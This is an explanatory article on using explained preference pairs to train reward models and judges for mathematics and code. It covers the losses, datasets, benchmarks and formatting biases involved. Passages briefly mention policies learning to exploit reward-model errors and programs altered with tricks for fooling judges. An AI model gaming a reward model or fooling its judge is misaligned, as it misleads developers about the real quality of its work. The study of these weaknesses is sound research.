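# Explained pairs of good and bad answers in training reward models for mathematics and code

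## Preference pairs, reward models and judges

A reward model scores or compares another model's answers. Developers use one where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The reward model learns from comparisons made by people, other models or automatic tests, and developers then use its scores in place of those judgments. A preference pair consists of one prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better answer. Most datasets contain nothing more. An explained pair also includes a written reason for the label, called the reference explanation. Explained pairs are scarce because good written critiques are expensive to collect, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH*, which presents a method for training reward models on human critiques.

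Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. As Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe it in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, developers first train a reward model on pairwise preferences from many crowdworkers, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Preferences in chat are often matters of taste, but in mathematics and code the better answer is usually the correct one, and somebody can check it. This makes it less obvious what a written reason adds to a label marking which answer is better.

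### Two example pairs

Two small invented pairs make the question concrete. In the first, the prompt asks how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. One answer is a single line, 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The other has a heading, numbered steps and a result in bold type. It counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, adds them and arrives at 53. The label marks the terse answer as better, and the reference explanation reads:

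> The answer 47 is correct. Six numbers (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) are multiples of both 3 and 5. The other answer adds 33 and 20 without subtracting these six, so it counts them twice and gets 53.

The second prompt asks for a Python function that returns the last n items of a list, where n lies between 0 and the length of the list. The better answer is bare:

```python
def f(xs, n):
    return xs[len(xs)-n:]
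```

The worse answer has type hints, a descriptive name and a documentation string:

```python
def last_items(xs: list, n: int) -> list:
    """Return the last n items of xs."""
    return xs[-n:]
```

> The bare function is correct for every allowed n, but the documented one fails only at n = 0, because Python evaluates `xs[-0:]` as `xs[0:]` and returns the whole list instead of the empty list the task requires.

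In both pairs the wrong answer has the better presentation, meaning features such as length, formatting, comments and naming that can change without affecting correctness. A reward model biased towards presentation would get both pairs wrong. Training on only these two labels could also produce the opposite bias, because they fit both "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the shorter answer". The explanations separate the two rules, since one points to six numbers counted twice, the other points to the case n = 0, and neither mentions length.

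### From pairs to scores

A scalar reward model outputs only a number for each answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes in detail the usual construction, which adds one small layer to a language model. The language model processes the prompt and the answer, and the added layer turns the language model's internal state at the last token (a word or word fragment) into a single score r.

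The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead for A gives a probability close to 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A score of 2.0 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

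Training adjusts the model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse))

Suppose that early in training the model gives the tidy answer 53 a score of 2.0 and the terse answer 47, which is the better one, a score of 0.5. The difference, better minus worse, is −1.5, so the model puts the probability that 47 is better at about 0.18, and the loss is 1.70. A training step raises the score of 47 relative to that of 53. If the two scores eventually swap, the probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.82 to 0.18, and pairs that the model has badly wrong get most of the correction.

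The formula takes only a prompt, two answers and a label, so an explanation, such as the sentence about the six multiples of 15, would have to reach the model some other way.

### From scores to a trained policy

The policy is the model that developers train against the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common way of doing this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In that paper, the policy wrote 64 answers to each mathematics question, and a reward model scored them all. To calculate each answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracted the group's average score from the answer's score and divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the tokens more likely in answers with a positive advantage, which scored above the average, and less likely in answers that scored below it. A further term penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference copy of itself,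 a common guard against a policy that learns to exploit errors in the reward model.

Such errors matter because the reward model's score is the policy's only training signal. If the reward model keeps scoring the answer 53 above the answer 47, each update pushes the policy towards well-formatted answers that double count.

A reward model can also select answers without training the policy, which is called best-of-N sampling. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 16 candidate answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. An error here results in one bad answer but doesn't change the model that wrote it.

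### Judges

A judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that compares answers in words and ends with a verdict. The reasons it writes before the verdict are called its rationale. Some judges are ordinary chat models with a suitable prompt, and others are specially trained for the task.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a judge whose instructions treat mathematics and code separately from conversation. For a mathematics or coding prompt, the judge must first solve the problem. It then evaluates both answers against its own solution, quoting or summarising them, and names A or B. On the divisibility pair, a judge that follows these instructions well would work out 47, find that one answer leaves out the subtraction, and choose the other.

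A scalar model gives a score without written reasoning. Chen and colleagues call scalar models direct and often effective but opaque, and they describe the reasoning of earlier judges as often superficial. Judges are also slower than scalar models because they have to write out their comparison. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a hybrid, CLoud, which writes a critique and then outputs a scalar score.

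Reinforcement learning can train a judge the same way it trains a policy, with judgements in place of answers. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, each judgement receives a reward, and the update favours those whose reward is above the group average. The simplest scheme is a verdict-only reward, which does not depend on the rationale. Chen and colleagues give +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

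Suppose there are four judgements of the divisibility pair. Two choose 47 and mention the double counting, a third chooses 47 because it is "more direct", and the fourth chooses 53 for its clear steps. With rewards of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the group average is 0.75. The three correct judgements each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. (Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.) GRPO applies a judgement's advantage to every token in it, so the tokens in "more direct" get the same advantage as those in the remarks about double counting.

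The method also needs rewards to differ within the group. If all four judgements earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, lists group size and reward diversity among the factors that determine how useful the estimate is.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Researchers usually grade both scalar models and judges by verdict accuracy, the share of pairs on which the model picks the answer labelled as better. Two benchmarks are in common use.

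*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, across chat, safety and reasoning. Random guessing scores 50%. The reasoning section has 447 mathematics pairs and 984 code pairs. The code pairs compare correct code with buggy code in six programming languages.

In five of its six domains, RewardBench 2 measures how often a reward model picks the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, on questions with several equally valid answers, has its own scoring rule. The benchmark has 183 mathematics prompts and no domain for code, so a high total score is at best indirect evidence of how well a reward model would judge a pair like the one for the list function.

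Neither type of model had a clear lead when Malik and colleagues published their results in 2025. A fairly small scalar model from the Skywork series had the best average, 84.1. On mathematics, though, it scored 77.6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model used as a judge, scored 89.8. These scores measure only verdicts, so a judge that picked 47 for being "more direct" would still get full marks.

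### Where an explanation can enter

A reference explanation can reach a judge through its prompt, as text to imitate, or as a standard against which somebody compares its rationales.

Putting the explanation in the prompt takes the least work, since the judge's weights can stay as they are. A developer might show the list-function pair with its explanation as a worked example, then ask for a verdict on a new pair, because an explanation of the pair being judged would usually reveal the verdict. Li and colleagues use a more careful version during training. When every sampled judgement of a pair is wrong, they add to the prompt a list of key points that a sound critique should cover, with marks for those that a failed rationale missed or misstated. A helper model that learned from human critiques supplies both the list and the marks. The prompt withholds the label so that the judge cannot simply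 switch its verdict. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces the failed one, and the judge can learn from the difference between correct and incorrect judgements in the group.

An explanation can serve as an example for the judge to imitate. Chen and colleagues gave a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a pair with its label and asked it to justify the choice. They joined each justification to its verdict and, before any reinforcement learning, trained the judge to reproduce the result token by token on about 8,700 examples. A prompt in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) also names the better answer and asks why it is better. A judge trained this way learns what a good justification sounds like, but it may not learn to find the error in an unlabelled pair, which it will have to do in use.

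When the explanation serves as a reference, the judge writes its own rationale and is rewarded if it agrees with the explanation. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract the core arguments from the human's critique and the judge's critique, then measure their overlap. A badly formatted judgement receives −1, a wrong verdict 0, and a correct verdict 1, plus a bonus if the overlap is large enough. *R-Align* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a second model checks whether the rationale identifies the points that decide the comparison. For example, a rationale that cites superficial matters of style fails if the reference identifies a calculation error. *R-Align* also defines spurious correctness as the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reason given in the reference explanation.

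With a bonus of 0.5, the two judgements of the divisibility pair that mention double counting get a reward of 1.5 each, the "more direct" one gets 1, and the wrong one gets 0. The average reward is now 1, so the advantage is about +0.82 for each of the two well-reasoned judgements and −1.63 for the wrong one. The "more direct" one has an advantage of 0, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. A different bonus would change these numbers, but the right verdict for a poor reason would still gain less than the right verdict for a good one. The drawback is that the reward now depends on the reference explanation as well as the label. If the explanation identified the wrong step as the error, the judge would get its bonus for repeating the mistake.

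## How explained pairs are made, and what a pair leaves undefined

How far a judge can trust a reference explanation depends on where it came from. Some ways of making pairs also produce the reason, because whoever made the worse answer knows what is wrong with it. Others produce only a label, and somebody has to work out the reason afterwards.

### Mathematics: sorting by the final answer

The easiest way to make a mathematics pair is to have a model solve the same problem many times and compare each final answer with a known one. In the typical version described in *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024), the model keeps attempting a problem until it has at least one right and one wrong solution or reaches a limit, which is 100 attempts for solutions that include code. Two standard problem collections, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), yielded about 6,500 pairs each.

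Nobody has to read the solutions, which saves labor but lets some errors through. On the divisibility problem, a solver who counts 32 multiples of 3 and 21 multiples of 5, then subtracts 6, also gets 47. Both counts are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the solution is labeled correct. Even an accurate label doesn't show where the error is. A solver who gets 53 instead of 47 may have miscounted the multiples of 5 or forgotten to subtract the overlap.

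### Mathematics: comparing single steps

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, narrowed the comparison from whole solutions to one step. They started from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss, but the score of an answer is now

β · log(probability under the policy / probability under a frozen reference copy)

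where β is a constant that controls how closely the policy stays to the copy. DPO therefore makes the whole better answer more likely and the whole worse answer less likely. In a long solution the first error often comes midway, so DPO also pushes down the correct steps before it. Lai and colleagues build their pairs in three stages to avoid this:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the developers keep the solutions with a wrong final answer.
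2. A person or GPT-4 checks each solution step by step and stops at the first error. That step becomes the worse half of the pair.
3. The model gets the problem and the correct steps before the error, and continues from there several times. The developers keep the continuations that reach the right final answer, and the first new step of one of them becomes the better half. Since a wrong step can still lead to a right answer, this stage may need another check by a person or GPT-4.

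The result is about 10,000 pairs, each with a problem, the shared correct steps, a chosen step and a rejected step. In one pair, the shared steps reduce the problem to finding the least positive number that differs from −2505 by a multiple of 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30. The chosen step divides −2505 by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get the correct answer, 3.

The rejected step contains an arithmetic error, because 12 × 210 is 2520 and the sum should be 15. Its method is sound, since subtracting 12 from 15 also gives 3. But the pair has no field for the reason a step was rejected, and its two steps differ in method as well as correctness. A model could learn from the pair to avoid the arithmetic error, or to avoid adding multiples of 12. One sentence explaining the rejection would be enough to show which lesson is correct.

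Locating the error helped the policy somewhat. With 5,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 61.7% to 64.1%, while ordinary DPO reached 62.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 54.8% to 55.8%, against 55.0% with ordinary DPO. When GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps instead of the model itself, the smaller model reached only 55.1%. Lai and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's wording, which is improbable under the smaller model and hard for it to learn. This 0.7-point gap is only 35 of the 5,000 test problems, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, it might also apply to a judge that has to imitate a stronger model's explanations word for word.

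*Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the idea by using a reward model to score every step, so training no longer depends only on the first wrong one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) gives examples in which a model trained with Step-DPO still fails to revise wrong steps it has already written. Chen and colleagues used all 10,000 of the original pairs, under the name Math-DPO-10K, to train their judge RM-R1.

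### Planting a described mistake

*Step-Controlled DPO* also describes a way to choose where an error begins. The method takes a correct solution, keeps the steps up to a chosen point, and has the model write the rest at a gradually rising temperature, which makes the output more random. The developer then knows where to look for the error but not what it will be.

Describing the mistake first gives the developer both. For the divisibility problem, the developer could give a model the correct solution with this instruction:

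> Rewrite the solution so that it adds the two counts but does not subtract the count of multiples of both 3 and 5.

The model should return a solution that ends in 53. The instruction, lightly reworded, becomes the reference explanation. Because the instruction caused the error, nobody has to guess at the reason for it. The two solutions will also have much the same layout and wording, so presentation will have little to do with the label.

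The developer still has to check the result, because the model may add a second mistake or correct the planted one, and then the explanation no longer fits the pair. Coverage is a harder problem, because the judge is trained only on mistakes somebody thought to describe, and a policy may make different ones. It is also harder to request a subtle misreading of a problem than a missing subtraction.

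### Code: tests and mutated programs

Automatic tests can sort programs into good and bad answers. *CodeScaler* (2026) had a model write eight programs for each problem, counted a program as good if it passed every test and bad if it failed any, and obtained 52,574 pairs. A developer who stored the details of a failed test with the pair would already have most of the explanation. For the list function, those details would be the input n = 0, the expected empty list and the full list that the program returned.

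Mutation starts from a working program and breaks it. The best-known example is Code-Preference-Pairs, a public dataset of more than 55,000 pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, its makers prompted a model to add bugs to the original code, sometimes swapped the broken and corrected versions, and deleted the comments that pointed out the errors. *Themis* (2026), a project on reward models for code, includes 54,969 similar pairs.

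Deleting the comments is necessary because a model that plants a bug tends to announce it. Suppose it changes `xs[len(xs)-n:]` to `xs[-n:]` and adds

```python
return xs[-n:]  # bug: returns the whole list when n == 0
```

A reward model could then get the pair right by looking for the word "bug". *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training judges, describes deleting the comment as a way to keep style from revealing the label. But the comment is also a good reference explanation, so a developer who moves it to a separate field instead of deleting it gets an explained pair rather than an ordinary one.

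Removing the error comments may still leave clues to the label. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, describes the accepted programs in Code-Preference-Pairs as having inline explanations and the rejected ones as having unmarked bugs. If explanatory comments appear mostly in the accepted programs, a reward model could predict the label from their presence alone. Mathematics data can have similar problems. For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues dropped about 30% of the Skywork preference dataset, mostly mathematics and code from a single source, to keep spurious correlations out of training.

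### Code: commits and critiques

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeFavor, which has two methods for making pairs from improvements to code.

The first, Commit-Instruct, uses commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code. Each commit includes a short message and the code before and after the change. A language model explains the change and discards the commit if the change is trivial or unclear. Otherwise, it writes a task that both versions could answer, rewrites the two versions to bring out the difference, and states a criterion on which the later one is better. Of 22,469 Python commits, 20,641 became pairs.

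The second method, Critic-Evol, begins with a weak model's attempt at a programming task. A stronger model reviews the attempt, names its defects and a matching criterion, and writes an improved version. If it finds no need for changes, there is no pair. An 8-billion-parameter model attempted 50,661 tasks, and a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, revised 82.1% of the attempts, which gave 41,595 pairs.

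Both methods produce an explanation as an intermediate step, but the finished example contains only the task, the two programs and the criterion. For the list function, it might include a criterion such as "handles edge cases correctly" but would omit the remark about n = 0.

Neither method runs the programs, so the labels also depend on the assumption that a program got better when a programmer changed it or the reviewer rewrote it. Liu and colleagues tested models on 660 pairs in which one program was correct and the other had failed a test. The reviewer, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, chose the correct program 55.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Models trained on the data did better, and some scored above 60%. The reviewer's score doesn't mean that nearly half the labels are wrong, because reviewing and rewriting a program is a different task from choosing between two. But a reviewer this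 weak at spotting bugs will also write some confident critiques of correct code.

Liu and colleagues removed all comments from the Critic-Evol programs, reasoning that a model's comments can make faulty code seem correct. Their experiments mostly support this. Two models trained and tested without comments chose the correct program 63.0% and 59.5% of the time. When comments were restored to the test programs, accuracy fell to 59.1% and 53.3%. When the training programs also had comments, the average across correctness, efficiency and security fell by four to five points in both models, though the smaller model's accuracy on correctness alone rose by one point.

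### Explanations from annotators

People can also write the reasons directly. The largest open collection of this kind is HelpSteer3. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons of language model replies, including 8,857 on code and 4,918 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Three to five annotators judged each comparison. Those who judged code had worked in software engineering, and none of the annotators could use language models for help.

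Each annotator placed the two replies on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. The guidelines asked for specific statements and prescribed the opening, so a justification of the list-function pair might read:

> @Response 1 is better than @Response 2. It works for every allowed n, while @Response 2 returns the whole list when n is 0.

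The dataset keeps the three scores that agree most and drops comparisons where even these are far apart. The remaining scores agree closely, partly because of this filtering. The annotators may still have had different reasons for their scores, since two people can prefer the same program, one for its correctness and the other for its comments.

Under the guidelines, an annotator should choose "much better" if one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, but also if the answers differ greatly in readability and formatting. Annotators of code also had to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style. These criteria are reasonable, but they mean that the same score can stand for a bug or for a messy layout, and a reader can tell which only from the written justification.

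Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for common words associated with different qualities. Of the justifications for code comparisons, 55.1% contained a word about correctness, such as "error" or "incorrect", 54.0% a word about clarity or format, and 38.0% a word about length or detail. The search covered only common words, so the true shares are probably higher. Presentation seems to have mattered to many of these annotators, so when a judge cites it on a HelpSteer3 pair, that reason sometimes matches the annotator's own.

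The justifications were available, but the reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on this data didn't use them. Their scalar models learned from the preferences alone. Their judge learned by reinforcement learning. Its reward fell as its numerical scores moved away from the annotators' scores, and dropped by a further 100 if the output had the wrong format.

### Explanations written to fit a label

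When pairs have no human justifications, developers often ask a strong model to write them. *R-Align* gave Gemini 3 Pro each pair with its label and had it write the reasoning leading to that label. It did this for Math-DPO-10K, for 8,000 pairs from Code-Preference-Pairs, and for a cleaned part of the Skywork data. For HelpSteer3, the model merged existing human reviews into a single explanation.

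Telling the model the label guarantees that every explanation ends with the right verdict, and it saves the cost of pairs on which the model would have chosen wrongly. The trouble is that a capable writer can justify either answer. Suppose that somebody had labelled the divisibility pair the wrong way round. A model asked why 53 is better could write:

> The second answer is better because it defines each count before combining them, so a reader can follow every step. The first gives a formula without justifying it.

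Every statement in this explanation is true, but it leaves out that 53 is wrong. The explanation makes the wrong label look better supported than it was, and a judge trained on it learns to prefer numbered steps and to justify that preference in respectable terms. The same thing can happen when the label is right, if the model describes the first difference it finds and never checks for the error.

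Mathematics and code offer some protection against bad explanations, because many explanations in these fields make claims that somebody can check. A developer can run the list function with n = 0, or count the multiples of 15 up to 100, but there is no such test for "easier to follow". An explanation of a correctness label therefore deserves suspicion if it contains nothing checkable, no matter who wrote it.

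*R-Align* acknowledges that it depends on the model that writes the explanations, and that one preference may have several valid reasons. It argues that the second problem is small in practice because strong models mostly give reasons that match the references. This agreement is some evidence that the explanations are not arbitrary. But models from different developers may give the same plausible but wrong reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than checking the mathematics or running the code.

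The alternative is to hide the label until the model has reached a verdict. In *RIGHTDIFF*, a model first lists up to six differences between the answers, in both directions, and supports each with short exact quotations. It marks a difference as material if it changes how useful the answer is, for example by changing a conclusion or dropping required content. It must also list any difference in length or formatting, and mark it as immaterial unless the task asked for a particular length or format. After further steps, the model reaches a verdict. The developers then discard the explanation if the verdict disagrees with the label or if a quotation doesn't appear in the answers. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise discards written evaluations whose verdict contradicts the label.

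If a pair is mislabelled, a model that judges well will disagree with the label, and the filter will remove the pair instead of keeping it with an explanation that justifies the wrong label. But the filter can't catch lucky guesses. Suppose the model finds the real reason in 70 of 100 pairs and guesses in the other 30. Half of the guesses will match the label, so 85 explanations survive, and 15 of them, about 18%, have nothing to do with why the better answer is better. The filter also removes pairs that the explaining model gets wrong, and many of those will be the hardest ones, where a judge most needs an explanation.

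### What the labels cannot settle

A small calculation shows what is at stake when a pair has no explanation, or a bad one. Suppose a scalar reward model considers only two features of an answer, each equal to 1 or 0:

r = a · correctness + b · formatting

The weights a and b are what the model has to learn. Now suppose that in every training pair the better answer is both correct and well formatted, and the worse answer is neither. The difference in score is

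r(better) − r(worse) = (a + b) − 0 = a + b

and the loss on each pair is −log sigmoid(a + b). The loss contains only the sum, so the data can't distinguish between two models whose weights have the same sum. With a = 2 and b = 0, the model cares only about correctness. With a = 0 and b = 2, it cares only about formatting. Both give the better answer a probability of sigmoid(2), or 0.88, on every training pair, and both have the same loss.

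The two models disagree on the running mathematics pair, where only the wrong answer is well formatted. Here the difference is a − b. The first model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88, and the second gives it 0.12. The table also includes a model that weights the two features equally and a type of pair in which both answers have the same formatting.

| Better answer against worse answer | Score difference | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 2 |
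|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and formatted against wrong and plain | a + b | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Correct and plain against wrong and formatted | a − b | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Correct against wrong, same formatting | a | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

More data of the first type doesn't help. The loss depends on a and b in the same way, so each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount and a − b, which determines the verdict on the running pair, keeps its initial value. A model that initially favours formatting still does after a million such pairs, even though its verdict accuracy on similar test pairs looks excellent. A penalty on large weights would pull a and b towards each other, but this only moves the model towards the middle column, where it prefers neither answer.

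Real answers have many more features than two. If length, comments and variable names also always go with correctness, the data fix only the sum of five weights and leave four degrees of freedom open. Actual datasets are rarely so one-sided, though some come close. Wang and colleagues point out that in the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, the better answers put the result in a box, while the worse ones put it after the heading "# Answer". If this held for all 447 pairs, a model that scored answers only by whether they contained a box would rank every pair correctly.

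### Breaking the tie

One remedy is to add a pair with the formatting reversed, such as the running mathematics pair. The model that rewards correctness has a loss of 0.13 on it, and the model that rewards formatting has a loss of 2.13, so the added pair pushes training to raise a and lower b. The strength of this effect depends on how common such pairs are. If they make up a share q of the data, the average losses of the two models differ by 2q, which is only 0.02 when one pair in a hundred is reversed.

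Pairs with equal formatting also help, since the formatting model does no better than chance on them. Planted mistakes tend to produce such pairs, and stripping comments from both programs helps make their formatting equal.

An explanation can show which difference between two answers matters, without any new pairs. For example, a training pair might rank a neatly laid out answer of 47 above a badly laid out answer of 53, with a reference explanation that identifies double counting in the second answer. *R-Align* gives a judge a reward of 1 if it chooses 47 because of the double counting, and 0 if it chooses 47 because of the layout.

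If the explanation is that the better answer was preferred for its correctness and that formatting didn't matter, then b = 0, and a + b = 2 gives a = 2. An explanation that covers the error but not the formatting is weaker evidence that b = 0. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, for instance, an annotator might have counted both but written down only the error.

A scalar reward model's loss has no place for an explanation, so the explanation can only help if somebody uses it to make a new pair. A developer who knows that the answer 53 is wrong only because the six shared multiples weren't subtracted can correct that step in the tidy solution and leave everything else unchanged. The new pair then consists of a tidy solution that gives 47 and a tidy solution that gives 53. On this pair, the model that scores correctness still gives 0.88, and the model that scores formatting gives 0.50.

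## The view that labels are enough

Many developers leave out reference explanations because they cost money and a bad one can make a wrong label look right. They can argue that whatever a model learns from an explanation of one pair, it can also learn from other pairs. From the divisibility pair alone, a model can't tell whether the answer 47 was preferred because it is correct or because it is short. It will be able to tell from a thousand more pairs, in some of which the correct answer is the longer one. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore spend all of it on labels and let the model learn the reasons from them.

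### Many well-chosen pairs and a scalar model

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, blamed the weaknesses of earlier open reward models mainly on their training data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. They then used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to train seven scalar models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the pairs they kept. Training used only the pairs and their labels.

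The selection starts with a loop, which the developers ran eight times to collect about a million pairs. People label a small "gold" set and language models label a larger "silver" one. The reward model trains on the silver pairs, and its performance on the gold pairs determines what to label next. For each gold pair, the developers retrieve k similar pairs from an unverified pool, where p is the probability that the current reward model gives to the better answer:

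k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5; otherwise k = 8 · (1 − p), rounded up

The developers retrieve eight similar pairs if the model gives the terse answer 47 a probability of 0.18, and one if the probability is 0.9. Several language models then label the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

Nobody reviews the remaining tens of millions of pairs by hand. If the reward model's ranking of a pair matches the existing label, the label stays. Otherwise, language models judge the pair again. A second reward model, trained only on pairs that people have verified, provides a further check.

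The best of the seven models had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. For an eighth model, the developers reversed the labels on some of the 14 million discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data. This raised the average to 88.6, which suggests that many public labels were the wrong way round.

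The results are more mixed in mathematics and code. On JudgeBench, which takes its pairs from difficult test questions, the best of the seven models chose the correct answer in 89.3% of mathematics pairs and 78.6% of coding pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model used as a judge, reached 87.5% and 100% at its highest effort setting. The benchmark has only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, so the scalar model was one pair ahead in mathematics and nine behind in code. The deficit in code may arise because a judge can trace a program on a particular input, such as n = 0, and write down what happens at each line, while a scalar model has to detect the bug without writing anything.

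These results depended on curation as well as quantity. In an early version of the project, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

Liu and colleagues also tested what human annotators need to label well. The starting model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. When the same annotators also saw a task description and a guideline for judging each particular pair, both written by a language model, their labels added 1.1 points. The full protocol, which also let annotators use search engines and told them to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question, added 3.2 points. The three groups of labels covered different samples of data, which had differed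 by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the 0.7-point gain from the guidelines could be noise. The 2.1-point gain from the tools and the rest of the protocol is more convincing. Any benefit from the guidelines came through the annotators' labels, since the reward model was not given the guidelines.

*Themis* applies the same approach to code, with more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages. Its labels cover five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, and security. The data include programs with inserted bugs, entries from programming contests, and commits that changed a single file. A commit qualified only if several language models all classified it as having one clear purpose, such as fixing a security hole. That purpose determines the criterion on which the newer version should be preferred.

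On the project's own benchmark of about 8,900 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter *Themis* model was right on 91.8% of the correctness pairs and 86.1% of the readability pairs. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size scored 87.3% and 75.1%. Generative models did worse. A 32-billion-parameter model from Nvidia reached 79.3% on correctness, and a 14-billion-parameter model called R3 only 56.8%. *Themis* partly attributes this to the coarse scores that such models write out, which leave a pair undecided if both programs get 4 out of 5. The benchmark somewhat favours the *Themis* models, because about nine in ten of its readability pairs come from the same commit-mining process as their training data, though from other repositories and later years.

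These scalar models do get slightly more than labels. For 65% of the training pairs, the prompt names the one criterion that decided the label, and for the rest it lists all five criteria or none. Without any criteria in the prompts, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.6% on correctness and from 86.1% to 82.1% on readability. Naming the criterion helps most where "better" is most ambiguous. A criterion is a very short explanation that identifies the quality that mattered without pointing to anything in the two programs. Adding it takes almost no work once the commits are sorted by purpose.

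### Repairing a bias with more pairs

The obvious objection to relying on labels comes from the calculation with two weights, a for correctness and b for formatting. If the better answers also tend to look better, more pairs of the same kind won't help the model learn which feature to reward. The Skywork preference dataset, which preceded the 40 million pairs and was used to train many open reward models, has a similar bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 of its pairs and found that when only one answer used list-style formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time.

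To measure the effect on reward models, researchers studied five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A language model rewrote answers to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People then compared the two versions in 100 pairs per feature, and each pair received three judgements. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs.

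Defenders of labels can reduce such a bias by adding more labelled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the worse answer, and left the label unchanged. In mathematics, the method would add headings and bold type to the incorrect solution and leave the correct one plain. Fine-tuning on these counterfactual pairs cut average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed accuracy on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The test used general questions, so it is unknown how much the method would help in mathematics and code.

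In the two-weight model, a repair can overshoot. Pairs in which only the worse answer is formatted lower b, and pairs in which only the better answer is formatted raise it. If b starts at zero, it moves in the direction of whichever kind of pair is more common, and stays at zero only if the two are equally common. Zero may also be the wrong target. Before the repair, the reward models in the experiment scored structured answers higher about as often as people preferred them, and training on the new pairs reduced that rate below the human one. To choose the right mixture, a developer has to know how much formatting should count, and an annotator's explanation could have supplied some of that information.

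The developer also has to suspect a feature before making pairs about it. The Skywork loop avoids this by searching for pairs that resemble the model's mistakes, whatever caused them. It seems to have worked for common differences in style. RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, has a hard setting where the incorrect answer is written in the more elaborate style. The best of the seven models trained only on the curated pairs was right 86.5% of the time in this setting, compared with 62.8% for the best earlier model. But the loop can only correct a bias that causes errors on the gold pairs. *Themis* also tested reward models on correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks for fooling judges. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters got only 57% to 58% of these pairs right, while the *Themis* model of the same size got 72% to 75%.

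### Letting the judge find its own reasons

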